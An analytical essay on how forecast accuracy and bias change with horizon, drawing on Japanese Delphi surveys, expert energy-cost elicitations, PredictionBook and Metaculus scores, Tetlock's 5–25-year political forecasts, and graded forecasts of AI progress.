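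The topics that came true early were also spread very unevenly across fields. In the 1992 survey, experts dated 46 life-science topics to after 2010, and 29 of these had come true at least in part by the end of 2009. Experts also gave many energy and space topics late dates, but only one or two in each field came true early. Yokoo suspects that people assume biology must take a long time. Experts looking about equally far ahead seem to have been too pessimistic about the life sciences but not about energy or space, so the horizon alone can't determine the direction of the error.

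Some topics came back in survey after survey. A treatment to stop cancer from spreading was always about 15 to 20 years away:

| Survey | Expected year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |

Where two dates are given, they come from separate medical and life-science panels that answered the same question. In the survey published in 2010, the experts expected a drug to exist by 2023 and doctors to be using it generally by 2032. Similarly, in 1971 the experts expected that by 1983 a system would keep traffic flowing smoothly across large cities, and in 1992 they expected an updated version by 2003. These long-range forecasts were too optimistic, but Yokoo chose them as examples of postponement, so they can't show how common it is.

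More recent gradings are broadly consistent with the earlier ones. The Institute for Future Engineering's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) covers 1,596 topics, mostly from the surveys of 1997 and 2001, and finds about 70% at least partially realised. Neither this figure nor the earlier ones show how far off the forecast dates were on average. The graders of the first five surveys decided not to compare expected and actual years because they often couldn't tell which year a topic had been realised.

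### Are the experts closest to a technology the most optimistic?

Delphi surveys usually ask experts to rate their own knowledge of each topic, so researchers can compare specialists with people from neighbouring fields. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, made this comparison for the German survey of 1993 and an Austrian one of 1998. Experts who rated their knowledge higher were more optimistic. Among those with the highest self-ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. The gap between specialists and others was largest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering innovations.

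Tichy's explanation is that specialists are personally involved and underestimate how hard it is to turn an invention into a product and get people to use it. This fits the larger gap for unadventurous innovations, where the remaining obstacles are less likely to be scientific.

This evidence is limited because it compares experts with one another. Most of the forecast events still lay in the future in 2002, so the comparison can show that specialists were more optimistic than other experts, but not whether they were too optimistic. The specialists could have been right and the others too pessimistic. Tichy's advice to mix specialists with other experts makes sense either way because it reduces the influence of any one group.

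We have good reason to expect specialists to be optimistic even if none of them is vain or dishonest. *The Quality of Expertise* argues that people choose to research a question because they think the research will pay off. Suppose a technology is 20 years away, and five young scientists guess 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. Their average guess is right. But if only the two most hopeful enter the field, the experts' average guess will be 12.5 years, which is 7.5 years too early. If the technology is 40 years away and every guess is twice as long, the experts' average will be 15 years too early. This selection would make optimism grow with the horizon rather than turn into pessimism.

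Some experts have agreed in hindsight that they were too hopeful. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked people who had taken part in a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had lost faith in the exercise.

Cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughtering the animal, is a more recent case. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021) collected 273 public predictions. Of the 84 with known outcomes, 75 were wrong. In 2017 the American company Hampton Creek said it would be selling cultured meat by the end of 2018. Renamed Eat Just, it made its first sale in Singapore in December 2020. The two-year delay was short for this field but longer than the planned horizon.

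These failures fit the first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run. We can't use them to test the second half, that people underestimate the long-run effects, because forecasts of cultured meat's place in the world's diet in 2040 or 2050 aren't due yet.

### When experts expected too little

Experts have made the opposite mistake about the cost of energy. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range. The low end of the range might be the cost that specialists see only a 10% chance of going below. Researchers can then check both the direction of the errors and whether the ranges were wide enough.

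*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares past elicitations for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. It also compares those costs with forecasts made using Moore's law and Wright's law from the data available at the time. The ranges from these formulas contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer. But almost all the forecasts from both methods underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think a likely reason is the spread of policies supporting clean energy, which changed the whole sector. If so, ignorance of the technology doesn't fully explain the experts' error, because the formulas, which don't rely on expert judgment, erred in the same direction.

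Forecasts of wind power costs fit Amara's law particularly badly. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared a 2020 survey of wind experts with one from 2015. Costs had fallen far more in those five years than the earlier experts had predicted, so their forecasts were too pessimistic over a short period, when the law says they should have been too optimistic. The costs predicted for 2050 were about half as high in the 2020 survey as in the 2015 one. The 2015 forecasts for 2050 may also have been too pessimistic, but the only evidence so far is that experts have revised them.

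Forecasts about the same technology can be optimistic about dates and pessimistic about costs. In 1987 a Japanese panel expected large amorphous silicon solar cells with an efficiency above 20% to be in practical use by 1998. Graders still marked this as unrealised in 2009. Solar power nevertheless grew much faster than the International Energy Agency forecast, because other kinds of cell succeeded. Unlike a forecast about one device, a forecast of total solar capacity can come true through any kind of cell.

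Expert elicitations and Delphi surveys also differ in which technologies they cover. An elicitation about wind costs concerns a technology that already works and has buyers, while a Delphi survey includes many ideas that may never work. Comparing the two therefore partly compares successful technologies with a mixture of successes and failures.

### Why experts might be biased

Researchers have proposed several causes for optimism and pessimism, and they wouldn't all produce the same pattern across horizons. The table gives the error each cause should produce if it acts alone.

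| Proposed cause | Short-range forecasts | Long-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | too optimistic | too optimistic by more years |
| Hopeful people become experts | too optimistic | too optimistic by more years |
| Rewards for bold promises | too optimistic | less affected |
| Poor intuition for exponential growth | slightly too pessimistic | much too pessimistic |
| Slow adoption | too optimistic about use | less affected once use catches up |

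No row changes from optimism to pessimism, so Amara's law needs at least two causes, one fading as the other grows. The company in the opening example made two such mistakes when it overestimated its early growth and assumed that growth would stay linear.

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. In *Exploring the "planning fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average but took more than 55. People did not underestimate how long others would take, which could explain why specialists are more optimistic than outsiders. But a thesis is one person's work over a few weeks, and it isn't obvious that the same mechanism applies to technologies, which depend on thousands of people, most of whom the forecaster has never met.

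The evidence on rewards is indirect. A company that says its product will be ready next year can raise money more easily than one that says 2045, and Tichy's finding about experts in business fits this. The finding would also fit if optimists tend to choose business careers. *The ideator's bias* (2019) proposes another reason, that employees overrate their own ideas when having them supports their identity at work. To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare experts' public forecasts with the private forecasts they make when accuracy is rewarded.

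Psychologists have tested people's intuition for exponential growth directly, though not in technology experts. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed people a rapidly growing series of numbers and asked them to continue it, and most of the answers were far too low. Engineers can avoid this mistake by calculating the growth. The results of Meng and colleagues also suggest that it doesn't fully explain the errors in energy cost forecasts, since the formulas extrapolated exponential trends correctly and still predicted costs that were too high.

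The Japanese gradings, which recorded why topics failed, give some support to slow adoption as an explanation. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, but cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction. In the early surveys, many topics failed because of social problems or lack of demand. For example, the experts expected voice-input programming by 1996, and the graders attributed its failure to low need. These reasons are the graders' judgements after the event. They explain why some forecasts were too optimistic, but they don't show that the late technologies eventually had larger effects than anyone expected.

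### Is the change of sign real?

Grading forecasts before all the predicted events have happened can make them appear to follow Amara's law when they don't. Suppose a panel in 2000 predicts ten events for 2005 and ten for 2020, and a grader checks them in 2022. The first ten all happen in 2008, so their average error is +3 years. Of the other ten, four happen in 2014 and six will happen in 2030, so their true average error is +3.6 years. But in 2022 the grader can date only the four early events, whose average error is −6 years. The grader would therefore find optimism at short range and pessimism at long range, although the panel was too optimistic on average at both.

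The same problem occurs in real data, where it affects both Mullins's expert forecasts, most of which had no dated event, and Fye and colleagues' finding that errors were evenly split between early and late.

A better test measures the share of events that happened by their forecast date. This counts an event that never happens as late instead of dropping it. If Amara's law holds for dates, the share should be below half at short horizons and above half at long ones. The test requires precisely defined events and a check of each forecast on its own due date. The published totals from Japan's surveys can't be used for this because they cover whole surveys, assessed on a single day.

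The evidence so far doesn't show that forecasts of arrival dates switch between optimism and pessimism as the horizon lengthens. Kurzweil was too optimistic at both 10 and 20 years. Japanese experts kept postponing the date they forecast for a cancer treatment, always expecting it within about two decades. In their long-range forecasts, technologies arrived early no more often than they would have if the forecasts were unbiased, except in fields such as life science. The International Energy Agency was too pessimistic at both short and long range, and the wind experts were too pessimistic over only five years. In these records, the direction of the error depends more on the technology and on what people are forecasting than on the horizon.

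The claim about effects is more plausible, because early growth is slow for many technologies and people do underestimate exponential growth. It is also much harder to test, because forecasters seldom put a number on a technology's total effect and can underestimate a technology by leaving it out. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched Japan's surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. Among graded AI forecasts, underestimates have been more common than overestimates, but the 2010 survey has no AI forecast to grade. A panel that stops asking about a technology just before it takes off has made a large error, which averages of date errors do not include.

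## Probability forecasts on public platforms and in tournaments

If an event never happens, graders can still give a probability forecast a Brier score, but they cannot measure the error of a forecast date. Most of the public data come from PredictionBook and Metaculus, two forecasting websites for hobbyists. On PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, anyone could post a question or judge its outcome. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has written resolution criteria for each question, and its moderators decide the outcomes. Its public data show a community prediction, the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones, so they describe a crowd rather than individuals.

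### Better scores at longer horizons

Dillon's 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts came from 1,846 users and covered 14,033 questions. The table shows how their scores improved with horizon.

| Time to outcome | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
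| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The expected score depends only on how far the forecasts were from 50%. It fell by 0.020 from the shortest to the longest horizon, while the actual score fell by 0.022. The gap between the two scores therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from forecasts being further from 50%.

Most of these extreme forecasts gave low probabilities. In Dillon's calibration chart, which covers about three fifths of the forecasts, 27% of those with horizons under a year gave the event a chance of about 10% or less, compared with 44% of those with horizons over five years. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance that people will land on Mars within six years will probably score well, even without knowing much about spaceflight.

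Dillon found a similar mix of experienced and inexperienced users at every horizon, so experience probably doesn't explain the pattern. But experience seems to matter more than horizon. Users who made a single forecast averaged 0.245, barely better than always saying 50%, while those who made more than 100 averaged 0.153. That difference is about four times the difference between the shortest and longest horizons.

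In Dillon's data on 798 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions, scores got slightly worse as the horizon lengthened, from 0.151 to 0.167 to 0.169. He labels these groups "<1 year", "2-4" and "5-10" in his table, but in his text he describes the last two as 1–2 years and over two years. The text is almost certainly right, because the longest Metaculus forecast in niplav's similar data had a horizon of less than four years. Dillon seems to have copied the labels from a table that groups users by their number of forecasts.

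The expected scores on Metaculus were 0.172, 0.193 and 0.192, all worse than the actual ones, so the crowd was underconfident. The gap again barely changed with horizon. The crowd gave less extreme probabilities to distant outcomes, whereas PredictionBook's users gave more extreme ones. Dillon counted each Metaculus question at every stage while it was open, so many questions appear in several groups. This overlap holds the questions partly fixed across horizons, which may be why the usual pattern appears on Metaculus.

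In later data from Metaculus, covering 1,374 yes-or-no questions resolved by March 2023, the correlation between the average Brier score and the time from publication to resolution was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### The same question, earlier and later

niplav made three comparisons on each platform. The numbers in the table are correlations between the horizon and the Brier score, so a positive number means that accuracy was worse at longer horizons.

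| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts, all questions together | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Whole questions, by how long they were open | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Earlier and later forecasts on one question | earlier ones usually worse | earlier ones usually worse |

On both platforms, forecasts on the same question became more accurate as the outcome approached, but the two differed in how accuracy varied with horizon across individual forecasts. On PredictionBook, questions that took longer to resolve drew slightly more accurate forecasts, which partly hides the improvement within each question. niplav suggests that long-range questions tend to be about population, climate and the movements of planets, which are easier to model than elections or markets.

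The correlations in the first two rows are tiny, and their statistical significance is easy to overstate. niplav's roughly 48,000 Metaculus data points were snapshots of the community prediction on only 557 questions, and two snapshots of the same question taken a week apart are nearly the same forecast. When each question counts once, the p-value for Metaculus is 0.81, so that correlation is no evidence of any effect.

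The evidence that earlier forecasts on a question score worse is more convincing than the estimates of how much worse. niplav fitted a line to the forecasts on each question and averaged the slopes. The Brier score worsened by about 0.003 for each extra day on Metaculus, and by 0.0025 on PredictionBook among questions with at least ten forecasts. At that rate, forecasts made little more than a year ahead would score worse than 1, the worst possible Brier score. Short questions probably inflate the average slope, because scores on them can improve by 0.03 in ten days. A simpler check is to subtract each question's average score from the scores of its forecasts. Earlier forecasts still score worse on both platforms, but the correlation is very small.

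Some of the improvement on a single question happens without anyone learning anything about its subject. Suppose a certain kind of earthquake has a 10% chance of happening each year, and the question is whether one will happen within five. A calibrated forecaster starts at 41%, because $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$, and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If four years pass without an earthquake, she says 10% and expects a score of 0.09. Her score improves because most of the period in the question is already over, even though she can't predict next year's earthquakes any better than those five years away.

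### Do distant events happen less often than people expect?

Dillon also found that events happened less often than forecast, and that this tendency was stronger at longer horizons. He fitted a straight line to the forecasts at each horizon, using half the data from users with at least 25 forecasts, to estimate how often events with a given forecast really happened:

| Time to outcome | Fitted line for a forecast $p$ | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 50% | Forecast of 90% |
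|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | $0.940p - 0.015$ | 17% | 45% | 83% |
| 1–3 years | $0.912p - 0.107$ | 8% | 35% | 71% |
| 3–5 years | $0.893p - 0.084$ | 9% | 36% | 72% |
| Over 5 years | $0.859p - 0.109$ | 6% | 32% | 66% |

For example, events that users gave an even chance more than five years ahead happened only about a third of the time. Most of the change occurs between the first two rows.

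As Dillon says, the lines are a rough description rather than a tool for correcting forecasts. The line for horizons beyond five years turns any forecast below about 13% into a negative probability, and forecasts that low were the most common at that horizon. When he tested the lines on the other half of the data, only the line for horizons under a year gave well-calibrated results.

Dillon's main explanation is that people neglect base rates. Most questions ask whether a particular event will happen, and most such events don't. He also noticed that he was reluctant to go below 10% for events that sounded plausible and were a long way off. He considered whether users might fall back on 50% when they had no idea, but forecasts of 50% were, if anything, rarer at long range.

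This is plausible, but Dillon grouped the forecasts by realised horizon. That would produce a similar pattern even if every user were perfectly calibrated, because a question like "Will X happen by 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

Take 100 events like the earthquake, each with a 10% chance of happening every year and a deadline five years away. A calibrated forecaster gives each one a 41% chance, and 41 of them happen. An analyst then groups the questions by when they ended:

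| Year the question ended | Yes | No | Forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 41% | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 41% | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 41% | 100% |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 41% | 100% |
| 5 | 7 | 59 | 41% | about 10% |

The forecaster appears to underestimate the probability of events at short range and badly overestimate it at long range, although she made all 100 forecasts on the same day with the same deadline and was right about how many events would happen. On PredictionBook, the early yeses would be grouped with a much larger number of questions about the next week or month, so they would barely affect the short-range results, but they would still be missing from the long-range groups.

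The same sorting can also make long-range forecasts look more accurate. In the example, forecasts have a Brier score of 0.35 on questions that ended in the first four years and 0.19 on those that ended in year five. The effect reverses for likely events, but about three quarters of the PredictionBook forecasts beyond five years in Dillon's chart were below 50%. Sorting by realised horizon may therefore contribute to both of his surprising results.

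How much this distortion contributes to the extra bias at long range depends on the mix of questions. Some, such as who will win an election, can't end years early, while others can end early only with a no. The distortion in the example is 31 percentage points, larger than any bias in Dillon's lines, so it could in principle account for all of the extra bias. Anyone with the data could check by sorting the forecasts by planned horizon and including only those whose deadline has passed. Until someone does, it would be unwise to conclude that people overestimate the chances of distant events.

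### Experts at 5, 10 and 25 years

Tetlock's early research avoids this problem because he asked about fixed periods. In the project he reported in 2005, experts forecast political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Both specialists and non-specialists were less accurate the further ahead they forecast, and how quickly their accuracy fell depended on the region, the period and what they were forecasting.

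Muehlhauser checked these results and found that accuracy had declined towards chance, but by less than he had expected. His expectation came from hearing the common claim that the results prove expert forecasts are no better than chance beyond five years.

Most of the 10-year and 25-year forecasts were still open in 2005 but have since reached their deadlines. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

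The table compares their Brier scores with those of someone who gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened by that horizon. This baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear: share that happened | Nuclear: baseline | Nuclear: forecasters | Borders: share that happened | Borders: baseline | Borders: forecasters |
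|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The forecasters' errors grew steadily with horizon, by about 0.002 a year on the nuclear questions and 0.005 a year on the border questions. But the baseline scores also got worse, because more countries change in 25 years than in 5. On the border questions, the forecasters beat the baseline by about a third at 5 and 10 years but by only about an eighth at 25, which looks like a real loss of skill.

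The evidence for a loss of skill is weaker on the nuclear questions. Specialists gave an average chance of 58% to countries that went nuclear within five years and 3% to those that didn't. At 25 years the averages were 72% and 9%, so specialists told the two groups apart at least as well as they did at five years. Non-specialists were worse at every horizon, but they didn't get worse at telling the groups apart over longer periods either. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists.

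Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb follows well-understood engineering, while political science offers less guidance about when borders will move.

The sample is very small. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all the nuclear events, and seven of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they admit that this biased the test in the forecasters' favor. The forecasters also had only about a minute for each country and had to round to the nearest 10%, so anyone who thought a country had a 4% chance had to write zero. About 65% of answers were zeros.

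These data show no sign of the growing overestimation that Dillon found. Forecasts of nuclear proliferation were on average 2 percentage points too high at 5 years, about right at 10, and 6 points too high at 25. Forecasts of border changes were too low by 3, 1 and 3 points at the same horizons. Rounding small chances down to zero will have lowered all of these averages somewhat. Even so, the direction of the error depended on the subject, and its size changed little with horizon except on the nuclear questions at 25 years.

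Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether people understand how risks add up. If an event has the same chance $f$ of happening in each of $T$ periods, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

A forecaster who sees a 10% chance in five years should say 19% for ten years and 41% for 25. Adding the risks would give 50% for 25 years, and repeating the five-year estimate would give 10%. The compounding formula fitted the actual forecasts better than addition did, but most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little. This would make people underestimate long-range risks, even if their five-year forecasts were right.

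A forecaster whose long-range forecast is lower than the formula's isn't always wrong, though. Suppose she thinks a country is equally likely to be uninterested in a bomb or committed to getting one, and that a committed country has a 20% chance of succeeding in each five-year period. Her five-year forecast is 10%, but her 25-year forecast should be about 34% rather than the formula's 41%, because a country that still has no bomb after ten years probably never wanted one.

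Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at the 25-year horizon. This suggests that much of the extra long-range error was scatter between forecasters, which partly cancels in an average, rather than ignorance they all shared.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project was a tournament for the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. It had far more forecasters and questions, but Muehlhauser notes that most of its forecasts had horizons of only one to six months. He reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report that shows accuracy up to about 375 days before questions closed.

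The chart shows how well forecasters separated events from non-events. The measure is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen question that ended in a yes than to a randomly chosen one that ended in a no, so 0.5 means no ability and 1 means perfect separation. About 375 days ahead, ordinary participants were close to 0.5. The superforecasters, a small group with the best past records, were well above it and did about as well at 375 days as at 125. Just before the questions closed, both groups were almost always right.

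Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year. That reading is fair, but the chart is weak evidence about longer horizons. A question that was open for three months can't have a forecast from 375 days before it closed, so the points at the longest horizons come from a different set of questions. Many of the questions also asked whether something would happen by a certain date, so some of the improvement close to the closing date is the kind described in the earthquake example.

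The chart shows that how far ahead a forecast is useful depends on who makes it. One year ahead, one group's forecasts contained almost no information about the outcomes, while those of another group in the same tournament contained a good deal.

### Forecasting the results of long trials

Statistical methods make it easy to compare forecasts of the same outcome at different horizons. David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used this approach to measure how error grows over horizons of 1 to 20 years. His data came from eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poorer countries.

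The method, called a surrogate index, predicts a programme's long-run effect from its early results:

1. Take a separate set of people whose early and late outcomes are both known, and fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones.
2. Use this model to predict the late outcome of everyone in the trial.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people who did not receive the programme from the average for those who did. The difference is the forecast effect.

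If a trial measured incomes ten years after deworming, Bernard could forecast that result from the first two years of data (a horizon of eight years) or from the first six (a horizon of four). He expressed all effects in standard deviations, corrected the forecasts for an average underestimate of 0.047, and looked at how the squared error changed with horizon.

Among forecasts of the same result, squared error grew by 0.0009 per year of horizon (95% confidence interval −0.0013 to 0.0031). Across all forecasts, regardless of result, it grew by 0.0026 per year. The long-range forecasts were apparently about harder questions, whereas on PredictionBook they seemed to be about easier ones. A mix of questions can therefore exaggerate the effect of horizon as well as hide it.

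The growth looked roughly linear, as the random-walk formula in the hindcasts predicts when the trend is well known. But the data are too sparse to rule out other shapes, or even to show that error grows. The deworming trial ran for 20 years, the next longest for 12, and the other six for nine or less. Researchers may also be more likely to revisit programmes with large early effects, and such effects may be easier to predict.

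Bernard then asked how much to believe a forecast as its noise grows. If a person's beliefs before seeing the forecast follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the noise in the forecast has variance $\sigma_t^2$ at horizon $t$, the weight the forecast deserves is

$$w_t = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_t^2}$$

The rest of the weight stays on the earlier belief. He set $\sigma_0^2$ to 0.054, the variance of the true long-run effects in the trials. If noise grows by 0.0009 a year, a 20-year forecast has a noise variance of 0.018 and gets a weight of 75%. If noise grows at the rate at the top of the confidence interval, the weight is 47%. Even within the period the data cover, it is unclear whether a 20-year forecast should get most of the weight or less than half.

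### When do forecasts become worthless?

Several researchers have extended their curves to estimate how far ahead forecasts stop being useful, but their estimates depend almost entirely on the curve they chose.

niplav looked for the horizon at which the Brier score reaches 0.24, close to the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. One type of curve put this at 18 years for PredictionBook and 3.6 years for Metaculus. Another, fitted to the same forecasts, put it at less than a day for PredictionBook and about 75 days for Metaculus. niplav prefers the first curve, since people clearly can forecast more than a day ahead, but warns against trusting any of the figures too much.

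The threshold is also too lenient. About 38% of the PredictionBook questions resolved yes. Someone who always forecast 38% would therefore score about 0.235 without knowing anything about individual questions, and their forecasts would never become worthless by this definition.

Tetlock and colleagues drew curves through their results at 5, 10 and 25 years. The curves suggest that soon after 50 years, forecasts of border changes will be no better than always saying 50%, while specialists' forecasts of nuclear proliferation will still be better than that after 100 years. Results at three horizons aren't enough to establish whether the curves have the right shape beyond 25 years.

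Bernard's estimates imply that a forecast's weight falls to 10% after 561 years if noise grows at a constant rate, after 68 years if its growth accelerates, and after more than 13,000 years if its growth slows. He doesn't present any of these figures as reliable, and his longest trial covered 20 years.

### One variable, five target years

The best way to compare horizons would be to ask the same people, on the same day, to forecast the same quantity at several future dates. Metaculus did this in a tournament on 30 measures from Our World in Data. Participants forecast each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, which are 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years after 2022. The tournament was open to the public, and a small group from the most accurate 2% of Metaculus forecasters answered the questions separately.

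The first two target years have passed, but the available grading is informal. A reader asked two language models in 2026 to compare the median forecasts with published figures, and they disagreed about several verdicts. A few measures are simple enough to compare directly, using the forecasts of the selected group:

| Measure | Forecast for 2023 | Actual | Forecast for 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
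| World population | 8.04 billion | about 8.09 billion | 8.18 billion | about 8.2 billion |
| Objects launched into space | 3,000 | 2,903 | 4,300 | 4,510 |
| Fastest supercomputer (10¹⁸ operations a second) | 1.5 | a little over 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The population forecasts were within 1% at both one and three years. The error for space launches rose from about 3% at one year to 5% at three, and the supercomputer forecast went from roughly 30% too high to more than twice the true figure. Accuracy seems to have fallen with horizon for two of the three measures, but the one-year forecast for supercomputers was much worse than the three-year forecasts for the other two. Three measures are too few to establish a general rate, especially as they were chosen because they were easy to check.

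Even checks like these can go wrong. Both models recorded a bad miss on deaths from terrorism, where the group forecast 19,000 for 2023 and the Global Terrorism Index counted 8,352. But the forecasters had expected deaths to fall, and the index counted fewer than 7,000 in 2022, so they were almost certainly forecasting a different series with a broader definition of terrorism. The comparison is therefore little evidence of their accuracy.

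This problem will probably get worse at the longer horizons. The tournament also included a question on the cost of sequencing a human genome, and the official series it relied on has had no new figures since 2022.

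## What graded forecasts about AI show

An indicator forecast predicts a measurable near-term quantity, such as a test score or a company's revenue. An arrival forecast gives a date for a major capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many AI indicator forecasts have now come due, mostly at horizons of one to three years. Arrival forecasts usually look much further ahead, so most of those that have come due are old.

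### Early arrival forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so the signed date error was +29 years, almost three times the forecast horizon. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they still could not.

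In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions that had already failed. If forecasters always put an event 20 years away, the predicted date gets a year later every year, as it did with the Japanese panels' forecasts of a cancer treatment.

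Forecasts of narrower achievements did better. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Patrick Levermore scored the answers in 2023 and judged that ten of the tasks had been achieved, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21. Multiplying every forecast horizon by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. The forecasts show no obvious bias at a horizon of six to seven years, though this rests on one person's grading on a single date.

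### One year ahead

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most respondents were fairly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The first five rows are benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems.

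| Measure | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
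| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with one clear underestimate and one modest overestimate. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast level. People who expected AI to change the world unusually soon therefore underestimated how much customers would pay for it within 12 months.

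Part of the revenue error came from a wrong starting value, as with the solar scenarios in the hindcasts. The survey gave a figure of $4.7 billion, part of which was months old, but the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8.

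The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, but three decisions by one company are too small a sample to draw conclusions from.

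Respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate over one year of results.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the earlier survey, but her revenue forecast was still much too low. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high, while the group's were about right. The 2026 survey, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and also includes questions on how much AI speeds up work. Its questions run to the end of the year.

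The accuracy of AI forecasts can vary considerably from year to year even when their horizon stays the same. The State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, makes about ten predictions for the following 12 months and later grades them itself. Its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 scored 57%, with half credit for partial successes, and the yearly scores ranged from 44% to 75%. A gap of 30 points between two small sets of AI forecasts can therefore arise without any difference in horizon.

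### One to two years ahead

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18.

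Many of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's first three rounds, which covered general AI progress, uses in science, and adoption. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has graded his own answers and other people's.

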